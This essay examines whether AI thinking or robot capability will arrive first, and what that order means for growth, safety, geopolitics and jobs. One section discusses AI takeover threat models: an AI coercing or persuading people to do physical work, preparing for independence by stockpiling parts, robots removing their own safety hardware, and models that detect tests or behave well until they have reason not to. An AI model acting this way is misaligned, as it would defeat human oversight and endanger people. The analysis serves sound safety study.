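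Mining may be harder to speed up. According to figures cited by another reader, finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes more than a decade on average. Planning and permits take another 1.8 years and construction 2.6. The author replied that slow construction doesn't prevent fast growth. If robots doubled every year and a mine took three years to build, the economy could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before, at a tolerable cost because mines are a small part of total capital. This addresses construction, but someone would still have to find eight times as many deposits and start work years before anyone needed the ore. Robots could explore faster than people, though permits might still take as long.

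The same reader asked who would finance these mines, since rapid growth could push up interest rates. The author agreed that this would raise costs, but thought owners could build cheaper, less durable equipment and that AI would bring in enormous revenues to pay for it.

Forethought also argues that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth, because people have found substitutes and new supplies. Another reader replied that the economy has grown only about 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years. That history makes a shortage unlikely during the next tenfold increase, but it is weaker evidence about the next thousandfold increase. Going from 100,000 humanoids to 100 trillion would be a billionfold increase.

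### Would superintelligence learn faster?

One reader of Forethought's post argued that a superintelligence would learn more from each robot it built, so it should need fewer doublings of cumulative production to halve the cost of a robot. The author replied that this would cause a single drop in cost but wouldn't make the learning curve permanently steeper. If AI learned ten times as much per robot, it would learn from ten billion robots what people would learn from 100 billion, and costs would then fall at the usual rate.

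The reader answered that intelligence can replace trial and error altogether. For example, modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time, while ancient builders might have needed a thousand failed attempts. Less intelligent designers might also eventually stop improving, while a superintelligence continued. The author partly agreed, and suggested that an AI might discover better ways to develop technology, as people did with the scientific method. If those gains came gradually, they could look like a steeper curve.

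The two views lead to similar forecasts at first, so early production data might not settle the disagreement. On the three-doubling curve, learning ten times as much from each robot would make growth about 2.15 times as fast. If that speedup came at the start, nine doublings would take about 2.4 years instead of 5.25. On a steeper curve, where growth speeds up after every doubling, the same nine doublings would take two years. But the ninth doubling would take about six weeks with the one-time speedup and a day and a half on the steeper curve.

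Some readers thought a superintelligence would skip ordinary robots. One suggested engineering organisms the size of fruit flies. If a thousand of them doubled in number every two days, they would weigh as much as ten billion 100-kilogram robots after about 100 days, and could then merge into larger machines. The author knew of no organisms that merge this way, and doubted that the engineered ones could take instructions flexibly enough. Forethought accepts that AI might skip to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology, but assumes in its estimates that AI is no more capable than top human experts.

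### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario with a stronger form of AI. In the version where AI developers keep racing, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. By mid-2028 the United States and China have created special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Human workers build the factories, following instructions from AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month.

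If the zones had to supply themselves, their economy would double in about a year. Trade would speed up this growth because the zones could buy materials and old equipment from the rest of the world, but that advantage would shrink as they outgrew the human economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligences could convert factories to new products about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War.

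They also compare the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Judging by the weight of the Empire State Building, Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs less than a million tons, and it makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the factory gets steel, batteries and chips from other companies, so a fair comparison would include those companies' mills, mines and chip plants. Forethought's calculation from manufacturing capital partly includes them.

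The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 12 million a year. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible two years later, with people in charge. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the scenario includes various kinds of robots, and manufacturers already make about four million drones and wheeled robots a month. If most of the scenario's robots were capable humanoids, the world would need at least 20 times its current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers within a year of superintelligence, unless AI designed robots that didn't need them. That seems too fast even with excellent management, since suppliers would first have to build the machines that cut the gears.

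The AI Futures Project team has since changed its dates more than its view of robot growth. In November 2025 it added a note to explain that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI when it published the scenario, while its members' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the team's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier.

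*AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, even though governments have agreed to strict limits on AI progress and robot production. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary of the plan, put annual growth at about 85% by 2032–33, which would double the economy in under 14 months if it lasted.

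A later start would leave more time for robot production to grow beforehand. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 instead of 2027 and humanoid production kept doubling just once a year, AI would begin with about eight times as much capacity. The build-up might then be faster than in *AI 2027*.

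## How much would each route speed up the other?

AI could design better robots and run factories more efficiently, and robots could build the chip factories and power plants that AI needs. The size of these gains depends on how quickly they feed back into AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides this feedback into three loops.

### The three feedback loops

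In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other methods that produce the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work. They mine raw materials and build and run more chip factories, along with the power plants that the extra chips need.

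| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and print enough chips | 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute, in the last column, is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation and conflict. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% for all three loops together.

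They expect the software loop to start first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research should come next. Much of its know-how passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI, and its experiments are physical. Chip production should come last because it requires advanced robots.

The delays could shrink as AI improves. Some software improvements already take much less than three months because they don't require training a new model. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates it would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist.

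The software limit is the most speculative. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would make training 100,000 times more efficient, and they guess that software could improve another ten-million-fold. Together, these gains would amount to a trillionfold increase in effective compute. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced roughly the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a trillionfold increase would equal four such jumps if the pattern held.

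Robots might add little speed at first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that global AI computing capacity already grows 3.3-fold a year. If robots and chip factories only doubled every year, as in the estimates for early robot growth, chip production would grow more slowly than AI computing capacity does now. But today's growth depends partly on AI taking a rising share of the world's investment, which can't continue forever. Robots could keep computing power growing after that share stops rising. At one doubling a year, a 100,000-fold increase would take nearly 17 years, or less if robot production sped up.

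### When would the software loop accelerate?

Automating AI research would speed up progress at first, but progress could then slow because good ideas get harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips only if doubling research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms.

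To see why, let *r* be the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose also that software twice as good does research twice as fast on the same chips. Each doubling of software then takes

2^((1 − *r*) ÷ *r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and the eleventh takes about a third as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% more time, and the eleventh takes nearly six times as long as the first.

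A trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. If *r* stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took six months, all 40 would take about four and a half years, and the last would take two days. Today's training runs take much longer than two days, so AI would also have to find faster ways to train or improve models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if every round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can keep accelerating but can't become infinite in a finite time.

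Published estimates of *r* range from below one to above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of them with a new estimate.

| Basis of the estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
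| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Tadepalli focuses on running costs because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. But having many AI researchers isn't enough if none of them can do the hardest tasks, so Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must quickly become able to do a larger share of research tasks.

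To estimate that share, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. On this measure, the central value for the rate of progress is 3.45, well above the required 1. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The 49% isn't a forecast, because the inputs are very uncertain and the model leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need.

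Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is already strong enough. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that this requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the index rose by about 16 points over roughly the same period. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% needed. The researchers think the staff probably overestimated the gain, but also that the gain per point is rising.

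### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

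If overall progress has doubled, research must have sped up by more than that. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI assistance doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and computing power for the rest. If computing power contributed the same amount as before, software would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

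Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a single doubling of the pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. The assessment also covers a company whose computing power was still growing, so it can't show how far software would improve on a fixed number of chips.

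AI's contribution varies greatly by task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude speeds up the code for training a small model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In a separate project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. However, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

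AI did much worse when it had to invent a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one that researchers had published but the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test has covered only one technique so far, but it suggests that AI is much better at carrying out research than at finding new ideas.

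People also still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026). If AI made everything else nearly instant, these decisions would take up most of the remaining time.

### Could fixed computing power stop the loop?

An AI company uses chips both to run AI researchers and to run their experiments. Better software lets it run more researchers on the same chips, but the researchers might then have to wait for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out this argument using a standard economic formula. If research labour *L* and computing power *K* have equal weight and both start at 1, the formula is

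pace of progress = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is zero or more, extra research labour can speed up software progress without limit. If ρ is negative, the speed-up has a ceiling, which is about 30 times at ρ = −0.2 and about three times at ρ = −0.6.

Even if the speed-up were capped at thirtyfold, ten years of software progress would fit into four months. So someone can accept that computing power will eventually limit the loop and still expect dramatic changes first. A threefold cap would restrict progress much more, and the data can't yet rule it out.

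History gives some reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold, while the research workforce has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If neither input could easily replace the other, chips should now be plentiful compared with researchers, and extra researchers should help a great deal. But experiments now need more computing power too, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and this weakens the argument.

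In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that computing power and research labour could replace each other in their basic model. When they allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, they found that both were needed.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to expect a bottleneck. Much of what researchers count as better algorithms may be better data, or a few methods that help mainly at very large scale. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would struggle to match past rates of progress, however clever they were.

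There may also be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. AI researchers have a similar problem when one training run has to finish before they can plan the next.

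AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so a million of them may have far fewer than a million different ideas. Trammell thinks an intelligence explosion could still happen if methods for dividing up research improve fast enough. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time.

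### Why slow experiments limit the gain

Outside AI research, the slowest experiments are often physical. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking followed by 20 days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and the experiments don't change, the project takes

80 ÷ 100 + 20 = 20.8 days

The project is therefore about 4.8 times as fast, and would be only five times as fast even if the thinking took no time.

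The table applies the same calculation to three fields. The durations are illustrative, except for the year of chip production, which is Davidson and colleagues' estimate of how long it takes to make as many chips as already exist.

| Project | Thinking | Physical work | Total after AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 4 years | 6 years of tests in animals and patients | 6 years | 1.7 times |
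| New material | 8 months | 4 months of making and testing samples | 4.1 months | 2.9 times |
| New AI chip | 18 months | 12 months of production | 12.2 months | 2.5 times |

Robots can shorten physical work that can be done in parallel. In ENPIRE, the 2026 project in which AI agents ran experiments on real robots, going from one robot station to eight made research on one task 2.5 times as fast. If extra robots did the same for the 20 days of experiments in the first example, the whole project would take 8.8 days, making it about 11 times as fast as it was originally instead of 4.8 times. This could work for materials, where a laboratory can make many samples at once, but drug trials would still have to wait for side effects to appear.

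Better thinking can also make each experiment more useful. If one in ten drug candidates passes its trials and AI raises that to three in ten, testing the same number of candidates produces three times as many medicines. Each medicine still takes just as long to test.

Estimates of AI's effect on science depend heavily on how far thinking can replace experiments in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula that allows a lot of replacement, giving cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 based on labour's share of research spending. If cognitive labour grew 100-fold and physical inputs stayed the same, research effort would grow by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. But if 30% of research time went on experiments that nobody could shorten or avoid, the work would be only 3.3 times as fast.

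Tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the whole economy in the same way. *Impact of AI on science part 2 beyond productivity debate* describes an estimate by the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation will raise output in 2040 by only 4% compared with no acceleration. That is very low if robots can soon do most physical work, but more plausible if many essential tasks still need people.

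### The case for broad automation

Erdil expects these limits to prevent AI from advancing rapidly through software alone. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without the stock of computing power more than doubling. He thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, because a researcher's job involves many messy details besides writing code and interpreting experiments. He also expects shortages of computing power and real-world data.

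Erdil still thinks explosive growth is plausible, but expects it to come from AI automating much of the economy. Companies would reinvest the extra output in chips, factories and other physical capital, and a larger economy would also produce more data. AI researchers in one data centre couldn't do all this alone. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, also argues that shortages of data and computing power are obstacles to self-improving AI.

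Some economic models support the idea that broad automation could be enough. Farboodi, Koh and Xia show in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) that accumulating data and capital can produce runaway growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly increase growth. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough without automated production.

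Davidson and colleagues agree with the broad-automation view that physical production could eventually drive very fast growth, but they argue that software could improve a great deal first. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing down, and progress then has to wait for chips and factories. In another, it improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI quickly finds faster ways to make chips and build factories. In a gradual scenario, close to what Erdil expects, progress accelerates only once all three loops are working.

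The 2026 evidence counts against part of Erdil's view. He didn't expect AI to speed up algorithmic progress substantially until it had automated much of the economy, yet METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic long before then. That is still far from the tenfold acceleration he thought unlikely, and it happened while AI companies were rapidly adding chips.

Software progress could also be too narrow to help much with physical work, which is close to Reed's objection. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could keep speeding up its own development without speeding up the wider economy as much. For example, such an AI might design excellent chips but run a building site poorly.

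The two sides' mechanisms can also work together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, explosive growth begins within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other fields. If that is right, a little automation elsewhere could make up for a software loop too weak to accelerate by itself.

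### What would extra spending return?

In the 100-day project, the best use of extra money changes as AI improves. The table shows how many days the developer would save by doubling the speed of either part.

| Current speed of thinking | Project length | Saved by faster thinking | Saved by faster experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 100 days | 40 days | 10 days |
| 4 times as fast | 40 days | 10 days | 10 days |
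| 100 times as fast | 20.8 days | 0.4 days | 10 days |

At first, spending on reasoning saves four times as much time as spending on experiments. Once thinking is four times as fast, both save the same amount of time, and after that spending on experiments saves more. This assumes that both improvements cost the same. If doubling the speed of thinking costs much less than doubling the speed of experiments, spending on reasoning would remain the better choice for longer.

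People who expect a software explosion think AI research is still near the top of this table. Its experiments run on computers, and better software can reduce the computing each one needs. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to do so. On this view, money spent on reasoning brings quick returns and later makes robots cheaper to develop. Money spent on robots today would do little for AI research, which needs chips more than robot arms.

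Erdil's view implies that AI research will reach the bottom of the table sooner. Extra reasoning would then be worth little without more chips, data and physical capital. He pointed out in 2025 that AI companies' revenue per advanced chip had stayed at about $10,000 a year since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become much more capable. Their revenue had grown because they used more chips. The flat revenue per chip may reflect competition and prices more than how useful the models were, and it predates the research gains of 2026.

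For drugs, materials and chips, robots could be worth buying much earlier, because physical work already takes up so much of the time. Waiting could also leave AI researchers short of chips for years if investors ordered new chip factories only after the researchers had run out of computing power.

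## Why does the order matter for safety, power and work?

The order in which cognitive and physical capability arrive affects not only investors' returns but also whether people could restrain a superintelligence, which countries would gain most from it, and who would lose their jobs first.

Two hypothetical worlds, with invented numbers, show what depends on the order. Superhuman thinking arrives on the same day in both. In the few-robot world, developers have concentrated on cognition, and only about 100,000 robots can do general manual work. In the many-robot world, 100 million such robots already work in mines, factories, power stations and homes, controlled by AI no smarter than the people around it.

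### How long would AI need people?

In the few-robot world, superintelligence would run on machines it couldn't look after. People would still repair the cooling systems, mine the quartz for silicon wafers and build the power stations. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed tracking when this dependence ends. It would end once there was what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories and mines to keep making more copies of themselves if all humans suddenly died.

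An AI that still depends on people for power and maintenance would eventually shut down if it killed everyone, so it has a reason to keep people alive if its goal is to keep running. People could also restrain it by cutting off its power or refusing to replace worn-out equipment.

AI's dependence on human labour is a much stronger argument against extinction than against takeover. Cotra accepts that AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still needing people for important physical tasks. Dictators depend on farmers, engineers and soldiers but still rule them, because anyone who refuses to work usually faces the punishment alone. Withholding labour would restrain an AI only if enough people recognised the danger and acted together.

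An AI could also get people to do its physical work by hiring, persuading or threatening them. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on gaps in AI safety, reports that some users have already come to believe that an AI is sentient and tried to do what they thought it wanted. But the note argues that the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Human helpers can get frightened, tell a friend or ask who is paying them, so an AI with its own robots would face fewer obstacles.

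The safeguard's strength therefore depends on how many people AI needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. An AI could hardly coerce that many in secret, but it might be able to coerce a thousand.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how few people AI could need before robots can do everything. Cotra thinks millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee, a journalist who has covered delivery robots and self-driving cars, thinks the number would be much higher, because the jobs robots can't do are scattered around the world. If machines do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. Lee's argument is convincing for today's supply chains, but an AI preparing for independence could stockpile parts or settle for cruder chips that need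 fewer suppliers.

Lee also points out that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that either companies will train AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or AI will become good enough at learning that it can work the knowledge out by trial and error. AI-directed human labour could speed this up, because a worker who wears a camera while following an AI's instructions also records how to do the job. That recording makes the worker easier to replace.

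The safeguard has two other gaps. It restrains only an AI that cares about what happens later, so it wouldn't stop a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen. Also, a superintelligence might not need ordinary robots if it could direct laboratory work that produced tiny self-replicating machines. Cotra thinks this is hard to rule out, while Lee thinks the necessary technology could take decades.

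If there were already many robots when superintelligence arrived, the safeguard could be weak from the start. How weak would depend on what the robots could do. A hundred million robots that folded laundry wouldn't keep a chip factory running, but a superintelligence might quickly write software that let them do other jobs.

### Do early robots teach safety or remove a safeguard?

Advocates of deploying robots early argue that people would learn from accidents while the AI was still weak enough to correct. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day would make 100 mistakes a day if it acted as intended 99% of the time. In a hospital, one of those mistakes could kill someone.

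Engineers are not well prepared for this. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot safety laboratory, explain that current standards are mainly meant to prevent hard collisions, so most robots that handle objects need safety fences around them. The standards don't cover indirect harm, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Self-driving cars have the best-developed safety methods, but these mostly involve avoiding contact, and a household robot has to touch things all day. Simulated tests may also be misleading, because a model may detect the simulation and behave differently.

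Alt and colleagues expect AI to acquire many separate physical skills as companies use it in more places. They reject the idea that a superintelligence will suddenly "solve" robotics. Gradual progress would give people time to decide what kinds of robots they want.

But they also explain why robots are harder to control once deployed. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but shutting down its robots might mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot online would allow remote shutdown but could also let in hackers, a risk in Isola's vision of internet-connected machines. A robot with tools could remove its own safety hardware. People may also forget how to do the work robots have taken over, and redesign buildings so only robots can work in them easily.

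The benefits of early robots would probably come well before the greatest danger. At the error rate in Rachman and colleagues' example, 1,000 robots would make 100,000 mistakes a day, more than any safety team could study. It would take far more than 1,000 robots to replace the people who keep mines, power grids and chip factories running. So a modest number of robots could teach engineers a lot while leaving AI almost as dependent on people as before.

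This compromise has limits. A single robot in the wrong place could be dangerous, for example if it let an AI run a biology laboratory without human help. And accidents caused by clumsy AI are little help in understanding an AI that behaves well until it has a reason not to.

In the few-robot world, people keep the safeguard at first but get little practice before they lose it. A superintelligence might design the robots and direct their production, and their number could double in about a year. Safety testers would have to assess unfamiliar machines designed by a system they might not trust, while governments and companies pressed for more robots.

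### Which order favours the United States, and which favours China?

The United States is ahead in cognition and China is ahead in making and using robots. The table compares them on two measures of computing power and two of robotics.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Estimated 2026 output of the leading AI chip company, in H100 equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
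| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 38,000 | 354,000 |
| Humanoids shipped by leading makers in 2025 | A few hundred or fewer each (Figure and Tesla) | More than 5,000 each (AgiBot and Unitree) |

The shares of computing power come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and American export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

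China is much closer to America in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A three-month gap might not matter much in ordinary times, but it could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, when America, with seven times as much computing power, could also run many more AI researchers.

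The industrial robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. Popa (2026), in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*, reports that China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025. The preliminary US figure comes from IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States but has about four times as many people, so it installed a little over twice as many per person. China's lead is clearer in using industrial robots than in making them, because Chinese brands supplied only 55% of the robots installed in China, down from 57% the year before.

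China also leads in humanoids, though estimates of their number vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide, 86% of them from five Chinese companies. TechNode (2026) reported a total of about 19,100, with more than 97% from Chinese manufacturers. A month later, TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gave China a much smaller share, using figures from the market research firm IDC. China's official production figure for the same six months was over 40,000. The table's shipments by individual makers come from Fortune (2026).

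The estimates also differ on what the robots do. In TechNode's August report, more than 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, while Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting data. The categories may explain part of the difference, since a robot that a company rents out to dance at a shopping centre could count as either commercial or entertainment. By Counterpoint's count, manufacturing and warehouses received 18% of shipments, or about 4,000 robots. China's humanoids are therefore not yet a significant workforce. China's main advantage is that it already has many of the factories, suppliers and engineers needed to build such a workforce.

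The few-robot world would favour the United States at first, because it could use its computing power to improve AI, design weapons and do research. It would then have to turn those designs into machines. Denain and Rivière found that robot factories take much longer to build in the West than in China. Unless AI sped up American construction or allied countries built the robots, China could catch up by producing machines faster, even with slightly worse models.

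The many-robot world would favour China, which would probably own most of the robots and the factories that made them. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that China's new five-year plan directs AI research towards physical uses, which would suit building physical capability first. But Chinese robots would still need good software. If the best controllers were large models in data centres, China would need either access to American models or many more chips. Small models that run on the robot would weaken this American advantage.

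Forethought argues that if an industrial explosion is fast, a nation that leads in both AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. No country leads in both now. The American lead in AI looks harder to copy than a lead in robotics, because advanced chips are much harder to make than robot gearboxes. But Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, so a war there could remove much of the American lead.

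Robots could also change who holds power within a country. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers who will carry it out. In a world with few robots, even a leader with superhuman advice would have to persuade those soldiers. Alt and colleagues warn that if robots replaced most soldiers, a coup could need the agreement of only a few senior decision-makers instead of thousands of people.

### Whose jobs would go first?

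In the few-robot world, AI would affect desk jobs first, because software spreads faster than robots and AI has far more examples of desk work to learn from. Forethought expects many displaced desk workers to move into manual jobs. That could push down manual wages, unless demand for new factories and power stations grew faster than the number of people looking for manual work.

In the many-robot world, automation would affect warehouse workers, cleaners and assembly workers first. Managers and engineers would keep their jobs longer, since the AI controlling the robots would be no better at planning than they are. This order could be harder on displaced workers, because an accountant can learn warehouse work much faster than a warehouse worker can learn accounting. Lee expects manual jobs to shrink gradually, with machines doing 95% to 99% of the work and people doing the rest. If production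 expanded enough, companies might still need many workers.

Current employment data fit the desk-first order, but the effects are small. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), companies attributed 208,000 US layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which are mainly desk work. By contrast, it estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

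The layoff count is unreliable because it depends on what companies say. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may not mention AI when it is the reason. The count also leaves out companies that stop hiring. The construction jobs come from investment in AI, so they could disappear if the building boom ended.

Call centres are a more direct test, because their workers need little more than a computer and a headset. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) found that employment was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its contact centres and business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still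 growing?* (2026).

Revelio Labs' data don't yet show the large shift into manual work that Forethought expects. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This could change if AI took over those jobs as well.

These figures can't show which order will hold in future. Companies have had good language models for several years and hardly any capable robots, so desk jobs would be affected first even if robots were about to spread quickly. A better test would compare employment at warehouses that bought versatile robots with employment at similar warehouses that didn't.

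### When forecasts count different things

Two AGI forecasts can be years apart even if the forecasters expect the same events. Suppose someone expects AI to match the best people at all desk work by 2030 and at manual work by 2036, and expects the AI economy to be able to run without people by 2045. They could give any of those years as the date of AGI, depending on how they define it.

Cotra quotes two common definitions of AGI. Under Wikipedia's, which covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", AGI would arrive in 2030. OpenAI's requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which would happen in 2030 if desk work makes up most of the value and in 2036 if it doesn't. Cotra's own milestone, self-sufficient AI, would come in 2045 because it requires the robots and factories to exist as well as AI that can run them.

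The published forecasts below also use different definitions, but whether physical work counts explains surprisingly little of the difference between them.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Does physical work count? | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | No | 2047 |
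| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2116 |
| Cotra, 2026 | AI can sustain itself without people | Yes, and the machines must exist | By 2036 |
| Lee | The same | Yes, and the machines must exist | In about 50 years |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts by experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). Both groups estimated when AI will beat top professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, they put it more than a decade later than Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI, which also needs robots, mines and factories. A difference in definitions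 can't explain the gap, because Cotra gives the earlier date for what is generally the harder achievement. Both groups must disagree with Cotra about how fast AI will improve, or about how hard it is to beat top professionals in *every* one of these occupations.

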